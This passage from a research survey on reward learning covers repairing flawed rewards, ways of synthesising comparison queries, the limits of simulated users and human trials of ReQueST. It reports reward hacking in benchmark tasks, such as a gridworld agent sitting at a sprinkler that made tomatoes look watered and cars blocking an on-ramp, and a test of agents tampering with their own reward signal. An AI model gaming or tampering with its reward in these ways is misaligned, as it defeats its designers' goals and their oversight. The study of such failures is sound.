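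Two extra terms in training keep the correction small. One discourages any change where the original reward ranked the pair correctly. The other applies where the ranking was wrong, and favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising the reward of the better one. If a reward function is mostly sensible but overrates a few things, these terms should leave the rest unchanged.

Comparing the agent's choice with the reference policy's can correct a flawed reward in far fewer comparisons than testing random pairs. Suppose an agent chooses one of 100 options. The flawed reward ranks option 1 first and option 100 second, but option 100 is actually best, and the reference policy's choice, option 2, is better than option 1. After one comparison between options 1 and 2, the method lowers the reward of option 1, and the agent switches to option 100. With random pairs, it would take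 about 50 comparisons on average for option 1 to come up. In a similar example, the method stops correcting the reward too early. Once the agent's choice is better than the reference policy's, every answer agrees with the reward, so the method makes no further corrections even if a better option exists.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks designed to produce reward hacking, with three runs each.

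| Task | What the flawed reward led to | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Strict lockdowns even when infections were low | 6,241 |
| Dosing insulin | Lower costs at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Controlling automated cars | Cars blocked the on-ramp so that highway traffic stayed fast | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | The agent stayed at a sprinkler that made dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

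After two rounds, the repaired reward led to much better behaviour than any alternative on three tasks, and about equalled the best alternative on traffic. By the end it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and its agents outperformed the reference policy on each. One alternative learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, it rewarded the agent for being at a tomato, so the agent stayed at one tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. In every training pair, visiting more tomatoes had been better, so the answers were consistent with this mistake.

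Two rounds of the pandemic task would take 12,482 comparisons, which is a lot for human users. Some of the insulin comparisons involve segments of 1,920 steps, which a person could hardly judge by watching. The simulated user instead compared the segments' total true rewards, with some random error.

Training agents for longer on the repaired rewards gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually got worse in the insulin task. The repaired insulin reward was reliable under the amount of optimisation used during the repair, but not under more. Similarly, a planner that scores 10,000 plans can find mistakes that one scoring 128 usually misses.

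Another alternative also learned a correction, but compared only trajectories from the agent that was maximising the current reward. In the tomato task, that agent headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The simulated user preferred the trajectories that visited more of those three, so the program raised their reward, and the agent never explored the tomatoes in the upper half of the grid. Every comparison was between variations on the same bad plan, and further rounds did not improve it. ReQueST's label queries are less vulnerable to this problem because a user can label standing at the sprinkler as neutral without seeing anything better, whereas comparison queries also require the program to generate a good alternative.

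## How are pairs of behaviours synthesised for comparison?

A comparison query needs two trajectories, where a label query needs only one, and its usefulness depends on how the two differ. Many methods ask for comparisons anyway, mainly because they are less work for the user. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, argue that labelling every state burdens people far more than choosing between whole trajectories. A 50-step clip from Car Racing takes 50 labels, while a pair of such clips takes one choice. With comparisons, the researcher also doesn't have to assign a numerical reward to each label, such as −10 for "unsafe".

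The drawback is that each choice carries at most one bit. Singling out one reward function among 1,000 equally likely ones therefore takes at least ten comparisons, even if every question splits the possibilities evenly and the user never makes a mistake. Fifty labels with three categories could in principle carry 50 × log₂3 ≈ 79 bits. (The real figure is much lower, since neighbouring steps usually get the same label.)

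The search is also harder because changing one trajectory in a pair may ruin its contrast with the other, whereas ReQueST can improve a trajectory on its own. According to *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a search for the pair with the highest information gain often gets stuck at a local maximum. Newer methods therefore avoid adjusting both trajectories freely at the same time.

### Reusing the planner's discarded plans

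Liu and colleagues' method, MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), is the closest to ReQueST. An agent first explores the environment without a user, and MoP-RL fits a dynamics model to the recordings. The agent acted at random in the simplest task and received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states in the others.

If the user can provide a few demonstrations, the program trains an imitator on them and runs it inside the dynamics model, replacing some of its actions with random ones. The program assumes that, of two runs from the same start, the user would prefer the one with fewer random actions. This gives the reward model its first comparisons without anyone answering a question.

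The agent then plans by the cross-entropy method, which samples plans in repeated rounds. The early rounds contain poor and varied plans, and the later rounds converge on those the reward model rates highest. At one random moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves some plans from every round as candidates for comparison, including the early ones that a planner would normally discard. Using only the final round would often force the user to choose between near-copies. Ten plans from each of five rounds would give 50 candidates and 1,225 possible pairs, all starting from the same state. The program estimates the information gain of the pairs with an ensemble of reward models and shows the user those with the highest estimates.

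Liu and colleagues contrast this with ReQueST, which starts planning with its reward model only after the user has finished. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because ReQueST's $J_+$ queries also follow the current reward model. The more important difference is that the MoP-RL agent acts in the real environment while the reward model is still learning. Its queries are safe to synthesise, but in an early episode a bad reward model could lead the agent into a trap. ReQueST keeps its agent out of the real environment until the user is satisfied.

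The main baseline was PEBBLE, a method from 2021 that has no dynamics model and builds its comparisons from behaviour the agent has carried out. In a maze where the agent knows its coordinates, both methods got 60 comparisons. MoP-RL succeeded in all 16 test runs after 30 training episodes, or after 18 if it had two demonstrations. PEBBLE's success rate was 81% after 100 episodes and 100% after 200.

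These counts leave out the preparation, which took 1,000 episodes for MoP-RL's dynamics model and 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. For a single user, PEBBLE therefore needs 350 episodes in total and MoP-RL 1,030. If both can reuse their preparation for later users, each needs 1,150 episodes for five users. MoP-RL therefore needs fewer episodes in this maze only if many people share one dynamics model, and Liu and colleagues justify the preparation by this sharing.

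When the agent received the maze only as an image, MoP-RL outperformed PEBBLE, even counting the episodes used for preparation. With 1,000 comparisons and 2,800 episodes in total, MoP-RL succeeded in 4 of 16 runs, and in 11 of 16 when given ten demonstrations. PEBBLE never succeeded, even with 8,300 episodes, although Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to images themselves. MoP-RL also earned a higher reward on a simulated itch-scratching task and trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip.

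PEBBLE can't plan with a dynamics model, so these results don't separate the benefit of better questions from the benefit of planning. The simulated user also made learning easier, because it never made a mistake and skipped pairs whose true rewards were too close.

### Asking what each kind of user would want

CRED (short for "counterfactual reasoning and environment design") returns to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights, as the earlier robotics methods did, and builds each question in four steps:

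1. It draws many sets of weights from the distribution and keeps a few that differ as much as possible.
2. It plans the best trajectory for each set, as if those were the user's true weights.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats this in other imagined environments and shows the user the best pair from any of them.

Each trajectory in a query is one that some plausible user would want. This splits the search over pairs into separate planning problems that standard planners can solve. It also means the user is unlikely to have to choose between two pointless behaviours.

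A fixed environment can hide the difference between two users. Suppose a delivery robot can take a 2 km route or a 3 km route, both free of asphalt. One possible user assigns a reward of −1 per kilometre travelled. Another assigns the same reward for distance, plus −5 for each kilometre of asphalt. Both prefer the short route with probability 0.73, so the information gain is zero. If the program synthesises an environment where one kilometre of the short route is asphalt, the first user still chooses that route with probability 0.73, but the second chooses it with probability 0.02, and the information gain rises to 0.47 bits.

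Trying every possible environment would take too long, so CRED uses Bayesian optimisation. This fits a statistical model to the information gains found so far, then tries an environment where the predicted gain is high or very uncertain. But Bayesian optimisation struggles when an environment has many adjustable parts, so an earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), used an autoencoder to compress a grid of 225 squares with variable terrain before the search.

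Tung and colleagues tested the later version with ten simulated users in three domains. They measured accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 in landing a spacecraft, 0.979 in carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and 0.906 in delivery navigation. It passed 0.95 within four questions in the spacecraft task and within ten in the coffee task.

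One baseline chose the most informative pair from random trajectories in a fixed environment. A second followed Christiano and colleagues' approach, acting on the current best guess of the reward but taking 25% of actions at random. CRED beat both, and the second levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the rival weights or the environment search made CRED slower or less accurate.

Choosing environments at random was also worse than searching for them, except in navigation, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. This was partly because random trajectories did not have to reach the goal and so covered a wider range of features. People might have trouble judging trajectories that never reach the goal, although simulated users do not.

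Tung and colleagues therefore included that baseline in a study with 25 people. Each participant answered six questions per task with each method. The researchers assigned the preferences to teach, which were keeping the coffee away from electronics and keeping the delivery robot off asphalt. The table gives the medians.

| | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
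| Accuracy, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All of CRED's advantages were statistically significant except its accuracy advantage over random trajectories on the tabletop task. Several outliers in that task may have come from people who did not follow the instructions.

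This is good evidence that people can answer CRED's questions. Six answers carry at most six bits, but they were enough to recover most of the assigned reward because the program had only four or five weights to learn. The study is weaker evidence that CRED can learn personal preferences, since all participants had the same goal, which fitted the features. The 2025 version openly assumes that the robot already knows which features matter, so a participant who disliked noisy routes could not have taught it that preference.

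### Calculating the pair directly

Info-Synth avoids most of the search by calculating where the two options should be. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) represent each option as a point in space and the user as the point where their ideal option would be. The closer an option is to the ideal, the more the user likes it. For example, each point might be a setting for a robot's controller, and the user would compare the movements that two settings produce.

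They assume that people answer unreliably when two options are almost identical and also when they are so different that there is little common ground for comparing them. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the squared distances of the options from the user's ideal, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \frac{d_B - d_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^2 + d_B^2}}$$

where $\sigma_0$ sets how noisy the user is. The numerator measures how much better *A* is than *B*. The denominator increases the noise when the options are far from what the user wants.

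If the user's ideal value for a single setting is 1 and $\sigma_0 = 0.25$, the user picks the better of 0.1 and −0.1 with probability 0.75. The probability rises to 0.98 for 1 and −1, then falls back to 0.75 for 10 and −10. If the noise were constant, the user would become more certain as the options moved apart, and the program would favour extreme pairs.

The program's current belief about the ideal has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how uncertain it is in each direction. Information gain is high when the program can't predict the answer but the user is sure of it. Nadagouda and colleagues deal with these two requirements in turn:

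- Putting the midpoint of the pair at $\mu$ makes both answers equally likely, which gives the first part of the gain its maximum of one bit.
- Placing the options along $v_1$, the direction of greatest uncertainty, makes the user's answer as predictable as possible once the ideal is known.
- The distance $r$ from the midpoint has no exact formula, so the program finds it by a search over that one number.

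The two options are $\mu + r v_1$ and $\mu - r v_1$, where $r$ is roughly the square root of the total variance. With two settings, a mean of (3, 5) and variances of 4 and 1, $r$ is about 2.2 (√5), so the program asks the user to compare (5.2, 5) with (0.8, 5). As answers reduce the variance, the options move closer together.

The calculation assumes that the belief is normally distributed. It also fixes the midpoint before choosing the direction and distance, so a pair with a different midpoint might be better. Still, it reduces the search from two whole options to one number.

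Nadagouda and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. The first used artificial data, with five trials of 100 questions each. In four dimensions, Info-Synth located the user's ideal more accurately than random synthesis or choosing from a pool of existing points. An older synthesis method did almost as well when the user's answers had almost no noise, but clearly worse at $\sigma_0 = 0.1$. The older method was not designed for this response model, so Info-Synth had an advantage.

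The second used people's recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The program could not turn an arbitrary point back into a readable summary, so it calculated the ideal pair and looked for real pairs with a similar midpoint, direction and distance. This predicted one user's choices about as well as scoring every available pair, and took much less time. Results for two other users were similar. The answers came from real people, but none of them judged a synthesised summary.

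In the third, the program tuned three numbers that control how a simulated wheeled robot follows a curved path. Each question compared the robot's movements under two synthesised settings, and a noisy simulated user favoured the movements that stayed closer to the path. Info-Synth performed best in all the reported tests, though choosing from a pool sometimes came close.

None of these experiments checked with people whether very different options are harder to compare. The assumption is plausible for summaries on different topics, but less so for driving. A safe drive and a crash are very different but easy to choose between, so Info-Synth would avoid some of the easiest questions. Like other noise models for simulated users, this one can make a method look good by sharing its assumptions.

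### Letting a language model write the behaviour

The methods described so far need a reward model or a distribution over rewards to guide the search. A language model can also generate behaviour from a description of the task. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o this way both before and during reward learning.

Before learning starts, the language model writes a plan for the robot, turns each step into code, and runs the code from different starting positions and with different parameters. Even if the resulting trajectories are poor, they make the pairs in the first questions easier to tell apart, because two trajectories from an untrained robot usually both look like aimless movement.

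During learning, whenever one trajectory is clearly preferred, the language model makes a slightly worse copy of it. It identifies a step that seems to have led to the preference, changes the state and action at that step, for instance so that the gripper closes a little late, and smooths the neighbouring steps. The program discards copies that differ too much from the original or that the language model does not judge to be worse.

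Such a copy helps to show which step made the difference. In two separately planned trajectories, every step may differ. Here only the edited step and its neighbours do, so the program can train the reward model to lower the reward at the edit and leave it alone elsewhere. At an edited step where the original's predicted reward is $r^*$ and the copy's is $r'$, the extra penalty is

$$\ln(1 + e^{\,r' - r^*})$$

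At the step the language model picked, the penalty is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal and 0.13 if the original's is higher by 2. At every other step, the penalty is the squared difference between the rewards. This works only if the language model picked the step that explains the user's preference. Otherwise, training credits the wrong step. The edited trajectory may also be physically impossible, because the language model changes the recorded numbers directly and smoothing them doesn't guarantee that a robot could follow the result.

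PRIMT compared behaviours without asking people to judge them. It used weighted logical rules to combine two sets of judgements, one from reading the trajectories as lists of numbers and the other from looking at selected video frames. Wang and colleagues tested it on two walking or balancing tasks and six robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. It learned faster and performed better than earlier methods that relied on language or vision models for feedback.

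PRIMT also performed almost as well as a version trained on answers from the true reward, and beat it on two tasks. The version with true answers did not have the invented trajectories, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o's judgements were better than the true answers. In tests on two of the tasks, leaving out the initial trajectories mainly slowed early learning. Leaving out the edited copies or the special penalty lowered final performance considerably, so the edits seem to have done more than add variety. Using GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o cut the cost by 94% and performance by 16% to 26%.

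### The current controller against an older one

A much simpler method is to pair the program's current behaviour with that of an earlier version. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, learn the function that an MPC controller optimises. For each question, the program picks a starting state far from those it has already used. From that state, it simulates the current controller and one drawn at random from the initial controllers and those learned in earlier rounds. The user compares the results, and the program retrains and adds the new controller to those it can draw from later.

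Both trajectories have to start in the same state. Otherwise, if the aim is to bring a system to rest, the user would prefer a trajectory that starts at rest to any other, and the choice would not show how well either controller works.

The method was tested on three simulated masses connected by springs. A scripted rule preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner and used the maximum force to break ties. From 98 of 200 starting states, the rule preferred the controller learned from 40 labelled pairs to one trained on 300. In 61 of those 98 cases, the two settled equally fast and the tie-break on force decided the preference, so the 40-pair controller was faster in only 37. On average, it took slightly longer to settle, 9.55 time steps against 8.86.

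Choosing 20 of the 40 pairs from a pool worked slightly better than synthesising them, with an average of 8.48 steps. The count of 40 is also too low, because a real user would have had to choose between the two controllers trained after each round. Instead, the program kept the one that scored better on the true measure. El Hasnaouy and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis method has no exploration term and can get stuck. If every controller so far has the same flaw, comparing them won't reveal it.

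### Five ways to build a pair

| Method | What it optimises | What it needs in advance | Who answered | What it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoP-RL | Plans for the current reward model, then information gain among saved plans | Recordings for learning the dynamics | An error-free program | PEBBLE |
| CRED | One plan per set of weights, then the choice of pair and environment | Features, dynamics and adjustable environments | Simulated users and 25 people | Random trajectories and best-guess behaviour |
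| Info-Synth | The distance between two options, after calculating their midpoint and direction | A space of options and a response model | Noisy programs and recorded human choices | Random synthesis, an older synthesis method and, in most tests, a pool |
| PRIMT | No single score: a language model writes and edits trajectories | A task description and a simulator | GPT-4o | Earlier methods with language or vision models |
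| El Hasnaouy and colleagues | The distance of each new starting state from earlier ones | Known dynamics and initial controllers | A scripted rule | Random choice from a pool |

None of these experiments included ReQueST as a baseline. Liu and colleagues discuss it at length but compare their method only with PEBBLE. MoP-RL's 60 comparisons can't be fairly measured against ReQueST's 400 or so navigation labels, because they come from different tasks with different simulated users. A direct test would give both methods the same dynamics model and the same amount of a person's time, with one person labelling steps and another choosing between pairs. Labels might well work better when a single bad step matters, as with the trap. Comparisons should work better when people can tell which drive they prefer but can't rate each second of it.

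## What does a simulated user leave out?

A person who labels steps or chooses between clips can lose concentration, misread a clip or find it meaningless. In most of the experiments so far, a program gave the answers, so none of this could happen. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most earlier work on learning from preferences also relied on such programs.

### Lookups, neighbours and noisy choosers

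The simplest simulated user looks up the true reward. Reddy and colleagues use programs that do this for navigation and Car Racing. They describe no deliberate errors in either program, and they call their assumptions ideal.

A synthesised digit has no correct label to look up, because nobody wrote it. For MNIST, Reddy and colleagues used a *k-nearest-neighbours classifier* trained on all the labelled digits. It finds the *k* labelled images most similar to the query and uses their labels to choose an answer. If three of the five nearest images are 4s and two are 9s, the most likely answer is 4. The classifier always answers with a digit, even if the image is a smudge.

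For comparison queries, the usual noisy simulated user follows the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, $\beta$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)]}}$$

Given the two paths with true totals of 2 and 1, the program picks the better one with probability 0.73 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.999 if $\beta = 7$. If $\beta = 0$, it picks at random. Some of the simulated experts in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) have $\beta = -1$, so they tend to choose the worse option.

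Since $\beta$ multiplies the reward, the same value gives different error rates on different tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) therefore rescaled the total rewards before setting $\beta$ to 7, which produced wrong answers on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. Most of these errors occur on pairs with similar total rewards. The chance of a wrong answer is 11% when the rescaled totals differ by 0.3, and 0.1% when they differ by 1.

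Simulated users make experiments possible that few groups could run with people. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 answers in each of ten runs to train a robot arm to press a button. At the speed Christiano and colleagues reported, about 1,000 answers an hour, a person would need 100 hours to supply the answers for that one setting. A simulated user also comes with a true reward, so researchers can score the agent against it. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) divides an agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from answers worked as well as learning from the true reward. Researchers can't compute this score with a real user because they have no true reward to use.

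### Simulated users with flaws

B-Pref is a benchmark that tests learning methods against six simulated users, called teachers. Oracle always picks the segment with the higher total true reward. Each of the others differs from Oracle in one way. Stoc follows the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, and Mistake reverses one answer in ten. Skip discards a pair if both totals are low, while Equal calls a tie if the totals are close. The thresholds for these two rise as the agent improves.

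Myopic gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it, on the theory that people remember the end of a clip best. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry about 65% of the weight. Under the navigation task's rewards, a clip that passes through a trap at step 10 and ends with two steps in the goal has a true total of −8, while a clip that avoids the trap and ends with one step in the goal has a total of 1. Myopic counts the trap as only −0.15, so it scores the clips 1.75 and 1 and prefers the first.

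Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, Quadruped, both methods did better with Skip and Equal than with Oracle.

Cheng and colleagues later published results for PEBBLE with most of these simulated users. The table gives total reward for the walking tasks and success rates for the robot arm.

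| Simulated user | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | not given | 93% | not given |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Most differences among the first four rows are within the noise, since results on Quadruped and Hammer varied enormously between runs. The damage in the last row is much clearer, and PEBBLE had two to four times as many answers in that row as it did at the lower error rate.

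The damage done by a given error rate also depends on the learning method. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested a method called MRN on Button Press. With 10% of answers wrong, it succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 93% for PEBBLE. With 15% wrong, MRN's success rate fell to 2.3%. The comparison with PEBBLE is rough because the experiments differed in more than the method. But MRN was designed to need few answers, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to use less feedback come to depend too heavily on its quality. Query synthesis also aims to use less feedback.

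B-Pref's simulated users are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to rate single segments, and these ratings are closer to ReQueST's labels. Its simulated user compares a segment's score with a threshold and is subject to the same kinds of error.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a question would yield 1 bit from a user who never makes mistakes. If the user answers wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, the information falls to $1 - H(\varepsilon)$, where $H$ is the same entropy as in information gain. At an error rate of 10%, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The last column below shows the minimum number of answers needed to single out one reward function among 1,000.

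| Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Fewest answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | about 340 |

Errors like these add to any doubt the question itself leaves. The question about the two drives in the passenger example yielded 0.53 bits because she would pick the expected one only 90% of the time. If she also presses the wrong button one time in ten, that 90% falls to 82% and the question yields 0.32 bits.

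The table is optimistic because its results depend on the program having the right error rate. A program that treats every answer as correct rules out the true reward the first time the user makes a mistake. With an error rate of 10%, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 answers is 88%. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers guards against this in principle, but it seems to help neural reward models very little. Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains from it. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 30% of answers wrong, PEBBLE scored 425 on Walker with a similar allowance and 431 without it.

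### How far real answers differ

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of a one-legged robot. They told the students only that the aim was to teach the robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task.

Cheng and colleagues taught the robot to do consecutive backflips with 100 of the students' answers, using a method that filters out suspicious ones. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of being wrong, all 100 would carry at most three bits. The prior training and the filter helped, but the answers were probably also more useful than the error rate suggests. Perhaps most of the pairs were too close to call. If users guess on 80% of pairs and are always right on the other 20%, they are still wrong 40% of the time, but the average answer carries 0.2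 bits instead of 0.03, provided the program can tell which pairs are clear. Results from tutoring dialogues fit this pattern. In *PEARL* (2026), a reward model agreed with experienced teachers on 94% of clear pairs and 69% of close ones.

The disagreement might also be the script's fault. A student who prefers a tidy half-flip to a wild full one has made an error only if the expert's reward is the right standard. Cao and colleagues make a similar point about their own study with five volunteers, noting that people do not judge by total reward alone. (They still displayed each clip's total reward above it as a reference, which presumably pulled the volunteers' answers towards the simulated ones.)

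*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by training the same method on scripted and human answers about recorded robot behaviour. The average score was 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. Scores on most tasks hardly changed, but on one set of walking data the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. (Two of the seven rows have the same scripted score and the same spreads, so one may be a copying error.) This suggests that a program can be a decent stand-in for people when the behaviour is recorded, although the results occasionally differ a lot. The comparison doesn't cover synthesised queries, because all the clips showed something that had happened in the simulator.

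### When the learner and the user share a formula

Like Bıyık and colleagues' simulated users, the 50 synthetic participants in *From Weights to Words* (2026) make choices according to the model the learning procedure assumes. The experiments with people are separate. Such simulations can show that the procedure recovers a reward when its assumptions hold, but they can't test those assumptions.

Shared assumptions can also enter through a method's settings. Zhou and Biyik's method includes a noise setting that limits how much each answer can change the reward model. They set it to 0.07 to roughly match the error rate of their simulated answers. When the value was too low, the reward model improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse. Someone who uses the method with real people has to guess how often those people will answer incorrectly.

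One precaution is to simulate the user's answers with one formula and learn the reward model with another. This should be easy in the *APReL* software library (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), where the user model is replaceable.

Changing the amount of noise may not be enough, because total reward can be the wrong thing to compare. In the navigation task, a clip heading for the goal and a clip heading for the trap both total 0 if neither arrives. A person would prefer the clip heading for the goal, but B-Pref's Oracle picks whichever clip comes second, because it picks the first only if its total is strictly higher. Exact ties are presumably rare in the tasks Lee and colleagues used, which give some reward at almost every step.

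The simulated user in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) compares single actions by their *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $V^*$ is the expected total reward from acting optimally, and $Q^*$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. In the navigation task, a step directly away from the goal loses about two steps of time at the goal, one for the step itself and one to make up for it. Its advantage is therefore about −2, while a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. With $\beta = 1$, the program picks the step towards the goal with probability of about 0.88. This is closer to how a sensible observer would judge unfinished behaviour, but it assumes the user knows the best course of action from every state.

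### Why synthesis makes the gap wider

A program that searches for informative queries also tends to find ones that are hard to answer, even when it chooses from recorded behaviour. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by the reward models' uncertainty made the Equal user report more ties than other selection methods did. The trained agents still did better, unlike in the Atari experiments, where choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random. But the Equal user can measure a tie exactly and report it, while a person who has to choose would be guessing.

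Synthesis can adjust a query until it lies almost exactly on a boundary. Suppose one of Reddy and colleagues' disagreement queries lies 0.001 inside the trap. If the square is 500 pixels wide on screen, that is half a pixel, and a person couldn't tell which side of the edge the query was on. The simulated user labels it "unsafe" every time. Such an error would hardly affect a deployed agent that keeps a small distance from the trap, but the experiment overstates how much the reward model would learn from a person's label.

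Strange queries are a more serious problem than close ones. A nearest-neighbours classifier can label any query, but the people in Baum and Lang's experiment couldn't always answer. Reddy and colleagues' result that somewhat unrealistic digits helped therefore doesn't account for human confusion, and may not hold for human users. In Car Racing, no person labelled the strange clips, so human confusion can't have contributed to the measured advantage of realistic ones. That advantage could be larger with human users.

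Optimising queries can make errors in the response formula more harmful. Suppose the formula predicts that a user will answer one odd-looking pair correctly 98% of the time and a plainer pair 90% of the time. The program estimates their value at 0.86 and 0.53 bits and asks about the odd one. But if the odd pair confuses people and they answer correctly only 70% of the time, it is worth 0.12 bits, less than a quarter of the plainer pair's value. In a test with a simulated user that follows the formula, the program would still appear to have made the better choice. The formula can also be wrong when queries come from recorded behaviour, but the program then has fewer strange candidates to choose from.

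B-Pref's simulated users depart from Oracle based on rewards, timing or chance, so none of them accounts for whether a clip looks like something that could happen. Skip discards a pair when both segments have low rewards, which removes some of the comparisons that queries are synthesised to obtain. If both clips show a car leaving the road, one slowly and one at full speed, a Skip user would never tell the program which is worse. A label query avoids this problem because the user can call both clips "unsafe".

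### Do realism and easier questions solve it?

Methods for synthesising queries already include some protection, such as ReQueST's $\lambda$, the tendency of information gain to select easy questions, Info-Synth's response model and the "About Equal" button.

Researchers have tested whether these questions are easier for people much better than they have tested the realism constraints. People found the questions from information gain and from CRED easier, but both methods used known dynamics and a few hand-written features, so none of the clips came from a learned image model that could produce nonsense. Reddy and colleagues compared values of $\lambda$ only with simulated users.

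Filtering out suspicious answers is another possible remedy, and it works well for ordinary comparisons. Cheng and colleagues' filter drops answers to which the reward model assigns a low probability, and reverses any with a probability below about one in 1,000. With 30% of answers wrong, their full method raised success on Button Press from 22% to 80%. The filter could do harm with synthesised queries, because when a $J_+$ query exposes a false positive, the user's answer is the one to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability. If that probability is low enough, the filter will discard or reverse the user's correction.

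## What happened when real people answered?

Two groups have run ReQueST with people in place of the simulated user. In both experiments, people judged clips from a learned simulator well enough to train a working agent. But neither experiment shows that synthesised clips trained the reward model better than other clips would have. In the more recent one, clips that a person made in five minutes by driving around inside the simulator worked at least as well as synthesised clips that took a computer four hours to make.

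### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a 3D arena that the agent sees in first person. The agent eats an apple by walking up to it. Two apples lie in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts up to 900 steps.

In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off. In the dangerous-blocks version, the agent must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them sets the reward the environment sends it. The reward is 0 when the blocks are about a metre apart, and each extra metre adds 1. One of the blocks stays wherever the agent pushes it, so if the agent pushes it three metres further from the other, every reward for the rest of the episode is 3 too high. The blocks stand for any part of an agent's own machinery that it could tamper with.

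Each version has three arena sizes. The apples are always the same distance from the agent's starting point, so a smaller arena leaves less room for error.

### 170 hours of human time

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each walking around the arena, which produced 15,000 recordings and about 10 million frames for the dynamics model. Their instructions were to explore as much as possible without falling off or touching a block, and to eat an apple only now and then. The model trained for about two weeks on eight GPUs. It learned to predict future frames well enough to show the gate opening when the agent stepped on the button. (The researchers trained a separate model for each of the six arenas, and the 160 hours are apparently what one of them needs.)

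The contractors taught the reward model by drawing *reward sketches* instead of choosing labels. While watching a clip, they used the mouse to draw a curve whose height at each moment was the reward, from −1 to 1. They drew 0 if no apple was in view or the picture was too blurry to understand, a quarter of the maximum for a distant apple, and the maximum for one directly in front of the agent. They had to drop the curve to −1 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block, even if an apple was nearby.

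One contractor spent eight hours sketching 500 clips in which the agent acted at random. Sketching the next 200 clips took another two hours. The program had built half of these for high predicted reward and half for low. (Rahtz and colleagues also say that each sketch took about 90 seconds, which would make 17.5 hours for all 700, so one of the figures must be off.)

The contractors were following heights the researchers had chosen. The experiment therefore tests whether people can read synthetic clips and rate them consistently, but it gives little evidence about whether the method can discover preferences nobody has written down.

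The sketches also needed a hand-written bonus, because they reward being near an apple and that reward stops once the agent eats it. Without the bonus, the best plan would be to stand next to the apple. The researchers added 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it should when a nearby apple vanishes. Standing beside an apple can earn at most about 63 over one of the agent's discounted 100-step plans, so eating it is better.

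### Fewer falls, fewer apples

For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, R2D2, by trial and error on the true reward, which in the cliff-edge version was +1 for each apple and −1 for a fall. R2D2 learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. ReQueST's agent ate about two of the three, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes contractors made while recording their exploration. An agent that moved at random ate about one apple and fell in roughly half of its test episodes.

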